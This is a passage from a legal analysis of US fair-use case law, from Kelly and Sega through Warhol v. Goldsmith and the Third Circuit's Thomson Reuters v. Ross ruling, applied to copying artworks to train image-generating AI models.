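*Perfect 10* also bears on lists of image links such as LAION-5B. The court held that Google did not display or distribute a full-size picture by sending a browser the picture's web address, because an address is only text. This reasoning protects whoever publishes the links better than it protects a developer who uses them to download the pictures.

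Developers can cite *Kelly* to defend the downloads themselves. The court approved the whole process of making thumbnails, including the temporary full-size copies. LAION similarly downloaded pictures, scored them and deleted them. So a company can copy complete creative photographs from the web, without permission and for profit, and still have a fair use defense.

The court's reasons in *Kelly* are less helpful to developers than the result. The court said that thumbnails do not reduce the need for the originals because people don't use thumbnails "for illustrative or artistic purposes". People do use image generators for those purposes. A developer can reply that training has no artistic purpose, since the program only calculates numbers from each picture. But if a judge counts the generated pictures as part of the use, *Kelly* becomes a fairly good precedent for artists.

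### Zillow's searchable rooms

In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit refused to extend the search-engine rulings to a website that kept users on its own pages. VHT photographs houses for real estate agents. Zillow, a property website, had a home-design section called Digs, where a user could search for marble countertops and see attractive rooms that had them. Zillow's moderators had selected and tagged 3,921 of VHT's photographs for these searches.

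Zillow argued that Digs was a search engine. The judges agreed that it was a type of search engine, but they did not think the label settled the question of fair use. Digs searched only its own collection and displayed the photographs at full size. Its results led to other Zillow pages or to shops selling similar items, not to VHT. Making the photographs searchable had not changed their purpose, which was to show rooms attractively.

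The court also found, on fairly thin evidence, that Zillow's use could harm a market for licensing VHT's photographs. VHT had licensed only a handful of photographs for other uses, none for a searchable database. But it was actively exploring licenses with home-design sites, including Zillow, so the judges considered the market more than hypothetical. Artists may be able to present at least as much evidence. The Copyright Alliance's brief in the OpenAI litigation cites Stability AI's agreements with Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group. Those agreements concern music, but a photo agency could argue that a company willing to deal with record labels would also deal with owners of pictures.

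Like Digs, an image generator gives people full-size pictures they can use and does not direct those people to the artists. But Digs displayed VHT's own photographs, while most generated pictures are new. Developers can also cite the opinion, because the judges mentioned the text mining and statistical analysis Google Books had made possible when they explained why it was much more transformative than Digs. They did not need that remark to decide the case, so it is not binding, but it shows some sympathy for extracting patterns from copyrighted works.

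### Taking programs apart

In the early 1990s Sega licensed other companies to write games for its Genesis console. Accolade considered a license but decided against it because Sega wanted to be the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Accolade decided instead to work out for itself what a game needed to run on the console.

Game cartridges store programs as object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs and people cannot read. Accolade's engineers bought a console and three cartridges, used a decompiler to translate the code into readable form, and printed it. They compared the three games to find what they had in common, then tested their conclusions on the machine. They recorded the console's requirements in a manual that, by their account, contained only functional descriptions, and Accolade used it to make its own games compatible. Accolade later added one piece of Sega's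 code that a new version of the console checked for before running a game. That piece was about 20 to 25 bytes long, and each of Accolade's games had at least 500,000 bytes.

In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992), Sega sued over copies of its code that Accolade had made while developing its own games. The Ninth Circuit first rejected Accolade's argument that intermediate copies infringe only if the final product does. The Copyright Act gives owners control over copies made at any stage, so intermediate copying can infringe even when the final product does not. A developer in California therefore cannot avoid the fair use question by showing that its model produces only new pictures.

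But the court held that Accolade's copying was fair. It ruled that taking a program apart is fair use when the copier has a legitimate reason and no other way to get at the ideas and functional elements that copyright leaves free. Otherwise Sega's copyright would have given it a monopoly over how games connect to its console, which would require a patent. Accolade had copied entire programs, but the court gave that very little weight because the final use was so limited. It also noted that Accolade had not been trying to avoid its own creative work, since it had developed most of the games for other machines first. The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, had come to a similar conclusion about a month earlier, according to the online treatise Digital Law Online.

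Eight years later, Connectix went further in developing software it sold for playing Sony PlayStation games on a Macintosh. Its engineers copied the console's internal operating software, the BIOS, from a chip and ran it repeatedly while they wrote their own version. They had asked Sony for technical help, but Sony had declined. The finished product contained none of Sony's code.

In *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation* (2000), the Ninth Circuit rejected the trial judge's view that Connectix had gone beyond what *Sega* allowed by using Sony's program to develop a product, not merely studying it. The court called that distinction artificial. Sony also argued that Connectix could have made fewer copies. The court answered that the method of copying had to be necessary, not each repetition of it, and that it did not want to supervise engineers' decisions in detail. It considered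 Connectix's software "modestly transformative", even though the software did much the same job as Sony's console.

Under *Connectix*, an AI developer would not lose the fair-use defense just because its training program processed the same picture many times or because it used the pictures to build a product. But the copying must still be necessary to reach unprotected material, and artworks meet that condition less easily than software does.

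### Google's reuse of Java commands

The Supreme Court's case involved copied code that stayed in the final product. Java, a software platform owned by Oracle, lets programmers call up ready-made tasks with short commands. Its declaring code defines the commands and organizes the tasks, and its implementing code carries out the tasks. Google wrote its own implementing code for its Android phone system but copied some of Java's declaring code. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains that this let programmers use commands they already knew. Google copied about 11,500 of 2.86 million lines, or 0.4%, according to ABA Journal's *Google's use of Java code was fair use*.

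The Court ruled 6–2 for Google. It assumed that copyright could cover the declaring code and held that Google's copying was fair. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that this code, if copyright protected it at all, was further from the core of copyright than most programs. He thought this made a ruling for Google less likely to undermine the protection of programs in general (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021). He also stressed how much of Java Google had not copied. He said Google had copied the lines "not because of their creativity, their beauty" (AllSides, *Supreme Court sides with Google in copyright battle against Oracle*, 2021).

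*Google v. Oracle* could matter to developers if a court decides that a model's weights contain copies of training pictures, because the Supreme Court found fair use even though Google's product contained thousands of lines of copied code. *Sega* and *Connectix* would then help developers less, because the products in those cases contained little or nothing of the original software.

Breyer's reasons in Google v. Oracle fit artworks badly, though. Paintings and photographs are at the core of copyright, so a broad ruling for developers would raise the concern about weakening copyright protection that he considered minor in Google's case. Developers copy each picture whole, and Stable Diffusion's creators chose some of theirs for being attractive, which is close to copying them for their beauty. A developer can still cite the decision to argue that building a new platform for creative work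 may be a transformative purpose.

### Whether pictures have anything like a hidden function

To rely on *Sega*, a developer must identify elements of pictures that copyright does not protect and that are accessible only through copying. Pictures contain many unprotected elements, such as how light falls on water, what a giraffe looks like, and how watercolor differs from oil. The judges in *Sega* referred to "ideas and functional elements", not function alone. The developer could argue that a model learns regularities across millions of pictures, that no person could work these out by looking, and that a computer must copy a picture to measure it.

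Five copyright professors defended a broad reading of the software cases when Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, appealed to the Third Circuit. In their *Brief of Copyright Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant*, Lee, Sag, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) argued that the trial judge was wrong to confine *Sega* to computer code. They pointed out that courts had approved the copying of library books and student essays without asking whether the copier had another way to reach the underlying ideas. In their view, those cases all involved a new and useful product that passed none of the original authors' expression on to the public.

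That account fits the book and essay cases well, but *Sega* less so. The Ninth Circuit allowed Accolade's copying because programs are unusual. It observed that people can usually see the unprotected parts of a functional work, such as the bookkeeping system in an accounting textbook, without copying anything. Software companies, however, distribute their programs in a form that people can't read, so the court gave Sega's programs less protection than "more traditional literary works".

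Artists can argue that pictures, unlike object code, are published for people to look at. Anyone can study a painting's palette, subject and technique by eye, as art students always have. A painter who forbids copying therefore doesn't gain a monopoly over the ideas in the work that a court would need to break. Even the professors' brief gives artists some support, because it describes legal headnotes as far less expressive than visual art. The Copyright Alliance says the software cases are distinguishable and that *Warhol* has undermined the older fair use decisions that AI companies rely on.

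The developer's answer is that people can learn from a picture by looking at it, whereas a machine needs a copy. That is true, but it only weakly supports a comparison with *Sega*, where nobody could get at the information without copying the code. The information in a picture is visible to anyone, and the developer needs copies because of how it chose to build its product. A judge could reasonably see that as a need for better tools rather than a need to reach ideas that a copyright owner has made inaccessible.

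The Google Books ruling did not depend on whether the copier could have used other works, but under *Sega* that could matter. Accolade could learn what the Genesis console required only by copying Genesis software, whereas thousands of old paintings that are out of copyright show the general look of watercolor. *Connectix* doesn't really settle this, because the court there refused to count how many times the company copied a program it had to copy anyway. Ross relied on the software cases without success and faced a similar problem. MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* reports that one judge at the appeal hearing noted that Ross already had access to the court opinions underlying the headnotes. Image developers have a better reply than Ross if they can show that too few free or licensed pictures exist to train on.

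### Separating what a model learns

Even if artists are right that pictures contain no hidden functional elements, a model may still take only unprotected elements from them. This is difficult to establish because training scores the model on the entire picture, with no separate score for unprotected elements. An original composition therefore affects the weights along with the ordinary shape of a tree.

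Accolade's engineers read Sega's protected code, and the court did not hold that against them. They kept a written manual of functional requirements, which a judge could read and compare with Sega's program. An image model's weights are a very long list of numbers that nobody can read in that way. A developer can test whether the model reproduces its training pictures, which is useful evidence, but can't give the court a document that lists only unprotected facts about watercolor. Since the developer has the burden of proof, this difference could be important.

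Developers have a stronger argument about competition. The *Sega* court distinguished between taking over the market for a particular work and entering the market for works of the same kind, and said that only the first could defeat a fair-use defense. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, and the court welcomed that because it thought copyright was meant to encourage more independently written games. An image company can argue that its customers are likewise making new pictures, and that artists have no right to be free of competitors.

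Artists have to distinguish Sega v. Accolade on its facts. Accolade did its own creative work and used what it learned from Sega's code only to make its games compatible with the console, while an image generator relies on its training pictures for the appearance of everything it makes. The court also noted that people who like video games usually buy several, so Accolade's sales did not necessarily reduce Sega's. A publisher, however, needs only one cover for a book and won't hire an illustrator if it generates that cover.

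## Warhol v. Goldsmith: judging a use by its purpose and its competition with the original

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts v. Goldsmith* arose from two pictures that competed for the same kind of magazine cover. The judges in the California image suits must follow it, and it is the only one of the three Supreme Court rulings that matter most in those suits to concern visual art. Its effect there depends largely on whether the "use" of a training picture is the training itself or the product a company sells afterward, a question the justices did not have to answer.

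### Two licenses for one portrait

In 1981 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith persuaded *Newsweek* to hire her to photograph Prince, then an up-and-coming musician. She photographed him in concert and in her New York studio, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. *Newsweek* ran a concert picture, and Goldsmith kept the others, including a black-and-white studio portrait. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use the portrait as an "artist reference", meaning an artist could base an illustration on it. The license let the magazine print the illustration twice in one issue, once at full page and once at under a quarter page, and allowed no other use.

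*Vanity Fair* hired Andy Warhol, who made a purple silkscreen portrait from the photograph. The magazine printed it with a credit to Goldsmith. Warhol also made 15 other works from the photograph, which Goldsmith did not know about until 2016. Prince died that year, and Condé Nast, *Vanity Fair*'s parent company, planned a special magazine about him. It asked the Andy Warhol Foundation, which held Warhol's rights, about reusing the purple portrait. It then chose one of the other works, *Orange Prince*, for the cover and paid the foundation $10,000. Goldsmith got no fee or credit, while *People* paid her $1,000 for a photograph in its own Prince tribute.

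Goldsmith told the foundation she believed it had infringed her copyright, and the foundation sued her for a ruling that it had not. The trial judge ruled for the foundation, reasoning that Warhol had turned a vulnerable, uncomfortable man into a larger-than-life icon and that anyone would recognize the result as a Warhol. The Second Circuit reversed on all four factors, reasoning that excusing a picture because it was recognizably a Warhol would create a "celebrity-plagiarist privilege". The Supreme Court affirmed the decision seven to two.

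### The majority's test

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion deals only with the first factor, because the foundation did not challenge the Second Circuit's rulings on the others. It also deals with only one use of the photograph, the 2016 license, because Goldsmith had dropped all her claims except those about that license and similar future licenses. The Court therefore expressed no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully make, show or sell the original prints.

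The foundation argued that *Orange Prince* was transformative because it had a new meaning, as a comment on the dehumanizing nature of celebrity. Sotomayor replied that many adaptations add new meaning. A film of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple* adds performances and music and may change how people understand the story, but the filmmaker still needs a license because the film is a derivative work. She therefore treated meaning only as evidence of a use's purpose, which she judged by what the foundation had done with the photograph, regardless of Warhol's intent. The foundation had sold a portrait of Prince to a magazine to illustrate a story about him, the same purpose for which Goldsmith licensed her photographs.

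Under *Warhol*, if the original and the later use have the same or a highly similar purpose, and the later use is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. Similarity of purpose is a matter of degree, so a judge must weigh how much the purposes differ against the commercial character of the use.

Sotomayor described two senses of justification. In the broad sense, a distinct purpose justifies copying because it promotes science and the arts without weakening the incentive to create. In the narrow sense, copying is justified if it is reasonably necessary to achieve the new purpose, as when a critic quotes the book under review. The narrow sense matters most when the two works have similar purposes, or when wide circulation of the new work could replace the original or licensed versions of it. Copying that merely helps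 convey a new message does not qualify, and Sotomayor wrote that a copier needs some reason other than "I can make it better." The foundation had no such reason for copying this particular photograph. Warhol had not chosen it, since Goldsmith's agency had supplied it to the magazine.

Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans show how the test can favor a copier. The soup company uses its logo to advertise soup, whereas Warhol used it to comment on consumerism, which worked because people knew the logo. But the test applies to each use separately, so Sotomayor thought the answer might be different if the foundation licensed the same painting to a soup business as a logo. Similarly, the fair-use claim for *Orange Prince* might have been stronger if the picture had appeared in an art magazine next to an article about Warhol.

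### Gorsuch's concurrence and Kagan's dissent

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with Sotomayor but wrote separately about the statute's wording. Section 107 refers to the purpose and character "of the use", so he thought judges should look at how someone is using a work, leaving aside the artist's aims and the look of the result. He read the four factors as a series of questions about whether a use substitutes for the original or complements it without reducing demand for it. This reading would strongly favor an illustrator who loses a cover job to an image generator.

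Gorsuch also listed what the Court had left open. The foundation might well have a defense if it showed the portrait in a nonprofit museum or in a commercial book about 20th-century art. The Court had not decided whether *Orange Prince* infringed, which would depend on whether it was substantially similar to the original elements of Goldsmith's photograph. His second point helps developers, since most generated pictures probably don't resemble any one training picture closely enough to infringe.

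Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, dissented and accused the majority of treating Warhol like an Instagram filter. Earlier decisions had asked whether a new work adds "new expression, meaning, or message", and in *Google v. Oracle* the Court had used Warhol's paintings as its example of transformative copying. She argued that a magazine editor choosing between Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's portrait would care which one the magazine printed, so the pictures were not substitutes. Sotomayor answered that a buyer's preference can't be the test, because a magazine might also prefer an unauthorized sequel over the original short story.

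Kagan argued more broadly that artists always build on earlier art and cannot always get a license, because some owners refuse and others charge too much. Developers make a similar argument about models that learn from existing pictures. But the majority rejected her view, so a developer cannot win the first factor just by showing that its model's pictures look new.

Kagan's most useful criticism is of how the majority described purpose. She argued that a film of a novel reaches different buyers in a different market, so under the majority's own test the film would have a different purpose and the filmmaker would win the first factor. Sotomayor denied this because her test also weighs how different the purpose is, whether the use is commercial and whether the copying is justified. But she gave no general method for deciding how specifically to describe a purpose, and judges will need one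 when they consider AI training.

### Google Books and Google v. Oracle after Warhol

The Copyright Alliance's claim that *Warhol* has undermined the older fair use decisions does not hold for *Google Books*. Sotomayor relied on that ruling three times and never criticized it. She quoted Judge Leval on why new purposes serve copyright's goals, cited his decision for an example of a use that gives people "otherwise unavailable information about the original", and repeated his warning against taking expression wholesale because it suits the copier's message. Book search therefore still has a distinct purpose under *Warhol*.

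*Warhol* limits how far developers can rely on *Google v. Oracle*, which they can cite for the idea that building a new platform for creative work is transformative. Justice Sotomayor denied that the Court had approved every innovative use in that case. She wrote that Google had used the copied code in a "distinct and different" computing environment and had copied only what was needed for programmers to keep using their skills. A developer who cites *Google v. Oracle* should now expect to have to show both that it used the copied works in a different setting and that it needed to copy them. Sotomayor also repeated that decision's remark that copyright may protect artistic material more strongly than functional material.

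### Appellate rulings on pictures since 2023

Authors Alliance, which filed a brief on the foundation's side in *Warhol*, examined the decision's effect in *A Comprehensive Review of Post-Warhol Appellate Decisions on the First Factor* (2026). The review covers twelve federal appellate opinions issued between September 2023 and January 2026. In six, the judges found the use transformative and fair. In five, they found it not transformative and ruled against the copier. In the remaining case, the court found fair use without discussing transformativeness. Authors Alliance concludes that *Warhol* has had much less effect than scholars predicted.

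Twelve opinions are a small sample, and the issuing court later vacated one of them. The perfect match between "transformative" and "fair" is also hard to interpret, because judges who already favor a copier for other reasons may be more willing to call the use transformative. But in the review, only the Tenth Circuit, in the opinion it later vacated, read *Warhol* as always requiring a copier to comment on the original, as some had feared. This matters to image developers because their models don't comment on the pictures they are trained on.

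Several rulings on photographs and video went against publishers that had used a picture for what it showed. The Fourth Circuit let a photographer's claim proceed against a news site that had used his picture of the musician Ted Nugent without credit. Zoppo's *Nugent Photo Copyright Dispute Offers Appellate Look at Post-Warhol Fair-Use Analysis* (2024) reports that observers thought this might signal a tougher approach to unlicensed photographs. In April 2026 the Second Circuit revived a videographer's suit against a hip-hop news outlet that had reproduced his video of Michael Jordan breaking up a fight. Mealey's' *2nd Circuit* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the outlet had potentially given people a substitute, so that they didn't need to "seek out (and pay for) the video". The Fifth Circuit found fair use in *Keck v. Mix Creative Learning Center* (2024), where a studio had put copies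 of an artist's pictures into kits that taught children to make art, and held that teaching was a sufficiently different purpose.

The rulings are less clear about justification. Authors Alliance reports that the concept is falling out of favor, and that in the 20 months before its review no appellate court had counted a lack of justification against a copier. That is hard to reconcile with *Romanova v. Amilus*, a May 2025 Second Circuit decision about a photographer's work. According to Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), the judges reversed a finding of fair use and emphasized that a copier must have a suitable justification for the first factor to favor it. They gave Google's book scanning as an example, and noted that the justified uses in earlier cases had not served as market substitutes for the originals.

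California judges have less guidance. The two Ninth Circuit opinions on the Authors Alliance list are unpublished, so they do not bind later courts. One concerns a photograph that the tattoo artist Kat Von D used as the basis for a tattoo. The jury in that case reached its verdict without examining fair use, although many people had expected the case to be the first prominent test of *Warhol*, as Plagiarism Today's *The First Major Impact of the Warhol Ruling* recounts.

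The disputes over the Nugent photograph, the Jordan video and the art kits all involved copies that people saw, so the rulings give little guidance on how to describe the purpose of training copies, which nobody looks at.

### Training or the finished product

Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright 'Fair Use' Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) reports that technology companies argue their systems study copyrighted material to learn to create new content. On this description, the use is training, and its purpose is completely different from that of the original picture, because people do not commission illustrations for programs to estimate the noise in them.

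Artists say that the use to be judged is the end product, which supplies people with pictures. Fifteen law professors and scholars made the equivalent argument about legal research in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), when the Third Circuit considered Ross Intelligence's copying of legal headnotes. They pointed out that Warhol had copied Goldsmith's photograph to create new art, but the Supreme Court looked at the ultimate use, which was the license to a magazine. They argued that a court should likewise look at what Ross offered its customers rather than at the training.

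This argument reads slightly too much into *Warhol*. The Court considered the license because it was the only past use Goldsmith still challenged. It did not hold that a later sale determines the purpose of earlier copying, and it left open whether Warhol had been entitled to make the prints. An artist who sues over training copies is challenging something closer to Warhol's making of the prints than to the foundation's licensing of one. Judges have also confused the two. Authors Alliance found four appellate opinions that tried to describe the holding in *Warhol*, and two of them treated the creation of *Orange Prince* as the infringing use, at least in places.

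But developers also have trouble keeping the product out of the analysis. The first factor concerns the purpose of a use, and developers adjust a model's weights so that it can generate images. Even the companies' own description of training ends with creating new content. Similarly, the Warhol Foundation would not have had a stronger case if it had described its purpose as sending an image file to Condé Nast.

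The precedents that developers like best also support judging copying by its end product. If the judges had described Google's scanning as converting pages to text, or Accolade's copying as translating object code, the companies would have lost their best justifications. A developer who cites these cases has more or less accepted this approach.

Ross told the Third Circuit that its use of the headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). But Sotomayor had already observed that most copying has some further purpose, in that it proves socially useful, and that this alone does not make it fair.

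If the end product does count, image developers can still argue that theirs has many purposes. Aistars and colleagues concede that generative AI can be "put to myriad uses", and they use this to distinguish the California rulings on language models from the Ross ruling. Ross's product had only one use, which was to compete with Thomson Reuters. Image developers can quote that concession, although their products have a narrower range of uses than a chatbot. People use an image generator to get pictures, which illustrators also sell for many uses.

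Artists could also use *Warhol* to argue that training does on an enormous scale what photographers already charge for, which is using a picture as raw material for new pictures. Goldsmith had shown, without contradiction, that photographers generally license their work to others who want to make stylized versions of it, and Warhol himself had paid for some of the photographs he worked from. But most generated pictures do not resemble any one training picture as closely as *Orange Prince* resembled Goldsmith's photograph, which weakens the comparison. Goldsmith recognized her photograph in *Orange Prince* at once, and the foundation did not dispute before the Supreme Court that the two were substantially similar.

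### How the description decides the result

The same training run can have several accurate descriptions, and the first factor comes out differently under each:

| The developer's purpose | The illustrator's purpose | First factor |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring patterns across millions of pictures | Making pictures for people to look at | Favors the developer |
| Building a general tool for making pictures | Making particular pictures | Leans toward the developer |
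| Supplying pictures to paying customers | Supplying pictures to paying customers | Favors the illustrator |

*Warhol* rules out some descriptions of a use's purpose. "Making visual art" is too general, because under that description the soup can paintings might fail along with *Orange Prince*. A more detailed description does not necessarily save a copier either. Sotomayor accepted that the foundation's purpose could be described as illustrating a magazine with a portrait that showed Prince somewhat differently, but she still found the difference too small. She started her comparison from the original's typical use, which for a celebrity photograph is to accompany stories about the celebrity.

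Two Third Circuit decisions from 2026 show how much depends on the way a court describes a use's purpose. In April, the court considered UpCodes, a website that republished technical standards word for word because building codes had incorporated them. The judges thought this was probably fair because the site had the distinct purpose of telling people "only what the law is", as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains. If they had described the purpose as giving builders the text of the standards, the site would have looked much more like a competing publisher. In September, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the court described Ross's purpose as "highly similar" to that of the headnotes it had copied, and Ross lost.

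### One portfolio, three products

Suppose an illustrator draws battle scenes for the covers of fantasy novels. She has 600 pictures on her website, licenses some of them to publishers and takes commissions for new ones. Three companies download all 600 without asking. Each trains its own model on them in the same way, but the companies sell different things.

**(a) A filter that detects violent images.** The first company sells social networks a program that scores each uploaded picture for violence. The program produces no pictures, so no publisher would buy its output in place of cover art. Its purpose is very different from that of the artworks whether a judge looks at the training or at the product, so the dispute over which one counts as "the use" hardly matters here. That difference should easily outweigh the fact that the company makes a profit.

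Under *Warhol*, the illustrator would have a weak objection if she argued that the company didn't need her pictures because plenty of other artists draw battles. Sotomayor considered the need to copy a particular work particularly relevant when the purposes are close or the new work might replace the original, and neither is true of the filter. The illustrator would have a better case if she already licensed labeled pictures to companies that train filters, because the company would then be taking for free something she sells for the same purpose.

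**(b) A general image generator.** The second company adds the 600 pictures to a collection of two billion, trains a model on the collection, and sells subscriptions to the model. Some customers make book covers, and others make birthday cards or sketches of a new kitchen. The first factor favors the company if the use is training, but if the use is supplying pictures, the purposes overlap for some customers only.

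Sotomayor could treat the magazine license separately from museum display because they were separate acts. The second company made its training copies once, for every customer, so a judge can't find the copying fair for birthday cards and unfair for book covers. The judge would have to describe the purpose of all the uses together, and evidence about what subscribers do with the model could matter a great deal. The illustrator's description is more accurate if most subscribers would otherwise have licensed or commissioned the pictures, and the company's is more accurate if most would never have paid an artist.

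The closer the purposes are, the more justification the company needs. It needs a broad collection to build a general model, but it doesn't need these 600 pictures. *Warhol* involved one photograph, so the Court did not have to say whether to judge necessity for each work or for the whole collection. The first factor could favor either side. The company would still have a stronger argument than the Warhol Foundation did, because a typical picture from its model contains nothing recognizable from the portfolio.

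**(c) A generator tuned to her style.** The third company further trains an existing image model on the 600 pictures and advertises covers in the illustrator's style for a fraction of her fee. Its customers are publishers that want a fantasy cover, so it is using her pictures to supply the same kind of picture to the same kind of buyer, much as the foundation did with Goldsmith's photograph.

The company can still say that the purpose of its training was statistical learning, but that is equally true of the company that made the violence filter. The Supreme Court held that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Because "statistical learning" describes every training run, a court can't use it to tell the fair ones from the unfair ones.

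A better defense is that the third company took only the illustrator's unprotected style. In *Warhol* the foundation sold a picture that contained Goldsmith's protected expression in a new style. The company instead keeps the illustrator's style and changes the scenes. If its covers copy no protected expression, they are not derivative works, so Sotomayor's worry about preserving the right to make such works doesn't apply. But the illustrator can still sue over the training copies, which the company made for a commercial purpose very close to her own.

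The company would then need what Sotomayor called "a particularly compelling justification". It can argue, more truthfully than the general developer, that it needed this illustrator's pictures in particular. That probably won't help, because the need has to serve a new purpose. A filmmaker adapting a novel needs that particular novel, but still has to pay for the rights. The first factor should therefore favor the illustrator fairly clearly.

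The result would change if an art historian tuned the same model on the same 600 pictures to test whether a disputed sketch was the illustrator's work. The historian would be using the pictures to learn about them and would not be selling covers.

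## Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence: the first appellate ruling on copying to train AI

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had copied a rival's legal summaries to train a search engine, had not made fair use of them. The court assessed the copying mostly by the product Ross went on to sell rather than by the training itself, a choice the Supreme Court did not have to make in *Warhol*. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", but copyright lawyers expect the court's reasoning to come up almost immediately in other AI suits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

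### What Ross copied

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that publishes court opinions with headnotes, which are short notes written by its own editors. Each headnote states one point of law and links to the matching passage of the opinion. Nobody owns the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. According to the Third Circuit, the company tells its editors to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible. The editors generally follow the court's language, but each headnote has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

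Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to solve problems with IBM's Watson computer. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain language instead of combining keywords. Ross had about ten million public opinions to search, but its program needed examples to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross hired a company called LegalEase Solutions to write them, and the work went as follows:

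1. A writer at LegalEase or its subcontractor, Morae Global, wrote a legal question, in thousands of cases from a Westlaw headnote. According to evidence the court quoted, headnotes were "an easy way" to frame questions.
2. The writer added four to six passages from judicial opinions and labeled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
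3. Ross had about 25,000 of these memos converted into machine-readable form and trained its program on them.
4. Lawyers who used the finished product typed in a question and received passages from public opinions. They never saw a headnote.

Suppose a Westlaw editor had written that a landlord who accepts rent after giving notice to quit waives the notice. The memo would ask whether accepting rent waives a notice to quit, and its best answer would usually be the paragraph the editor had linked to that statement. Ross therefore benefited from both the editor's wording and the editor's judgment about which paragraph settles the point.

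Ross sold the result as an alternative to Westlaw. It advertised direct comparisons at similar prices, its executives hoped customers would switch, and some law firms did. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its platform the next year and blamed the cost of the suit, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026).

### How the judge arrived at 2,243 headnotes

Thomson Reuters had to prove that the memo writers copied its headnotes rather than drawing the same questions from the judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. Judge Stephanos Bibas considered this the main dispute on infringement in his 2025 opinion for the District of Delaware.

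The deciding evidence of copying came from Ross's own expert, who discussed 2,830 headnotes. The matching memo questions closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the court opinions. Bibas compared each headnote with its memo question and opinion, and concluded that for 2,243 headnotes, any reasonable juror would have to find that the writers had copied. On appeal, Ross did not dispute the copying or its responsibility for what LegalEase and Morae had done.

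This method favored headnotes that an editor had substantially reworded. If the judge in the landlord case had written nearly the same sentence as the editor, a memo question close to both would not show which one it came from. The Third Circuit therefore did not need to decide, and left open, whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats a court's words exactly. The 2,243 headnotes are about 9% of the roughly 25,000 that Ross said in its opening brief it had used, according to Law360.

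### Two rulings by the same trial judge

Bibas is a Third Circuit judge who was sitting temporarily as a trial judge. In 2023 he largely denied summary judgment because the parties disputed the facts, so a jury could still have found fair use. On February 11, 2025, he revised that ruling and granted partial summary judgment to Thomson Reuters. He was the first US judge to decide how fair use applies to AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

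Bibas applied *Warhol*'s test of shared purpose and commercial use and found that Ross had copied the headnotes to build a tool that competed with Westlaw. Ross argued that the headnotes had become "numerical data" and never reached a user. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* explains that Bibas rejected this argument and distinguished Ross's copying from the intermediate copying in the software cases.

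In his ruling, Bibas did not discuss the decisions that had allowed plagiarism checkers and book search engines to copy whole works, although Ross had also built a search tool. Sag (2025) criticized this omission in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. He also objected that Bibas noted Ross's AI was not generative without explaining what difference that made.

Bibas let Ross appeal before trial on whether the headnotes were original and whether the copying was fair. He called both questions "hard under existing precedent" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal*, 2026). In its opening brief, Ross called its use "spectacularly transformative" (Bloomberg Law, *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling*, 2025). The appeal judges spent much of the June 2026 hearing on that claim and on whether Ross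 had built a substitute for Westlaw, MLex reported. Ross conceded at the hearing that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler.

### The Third Circuit's reasoning

The judges first held that the 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright. The law requires very little creativity, and Westlaw's editors had chosen which points of law mattered and how to express them.

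On the purpose and character of the use, Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross used them only in training. According to Brinsa, the judges accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference, but they called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies ultimately used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law.

The judges also distinguished the precedents Bibas had passed over. Google's book search had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted its customers to stop using Westlaw. In the software cases, copying had been necessary to reach functional elements and make programs work together, but Ross could have had its questions written from the ten million free opinions. It used headnotes because that was faster, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

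**Nature of the work.** The headnotes were published and largely factual, so this factor slightly favored Ross.

On the third fair-use factor, the amount copied, Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The appeal judges replied that each headnote was a complete work, and that Ross had taken more than it needed because it had no transformative purpose and the court opinions were free. Bibas had counted this factor for Ross because its product showed the public no headnotes. The appeal judges' approach makes the third factor depend heavily on the first, the purpose of the use.

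The effect on the market counted against Ross because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. The judges also considered licenses for training data. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes them as finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". They noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on its headnotes, and they did not think the absence of licenses to other companies proved that no market existed.

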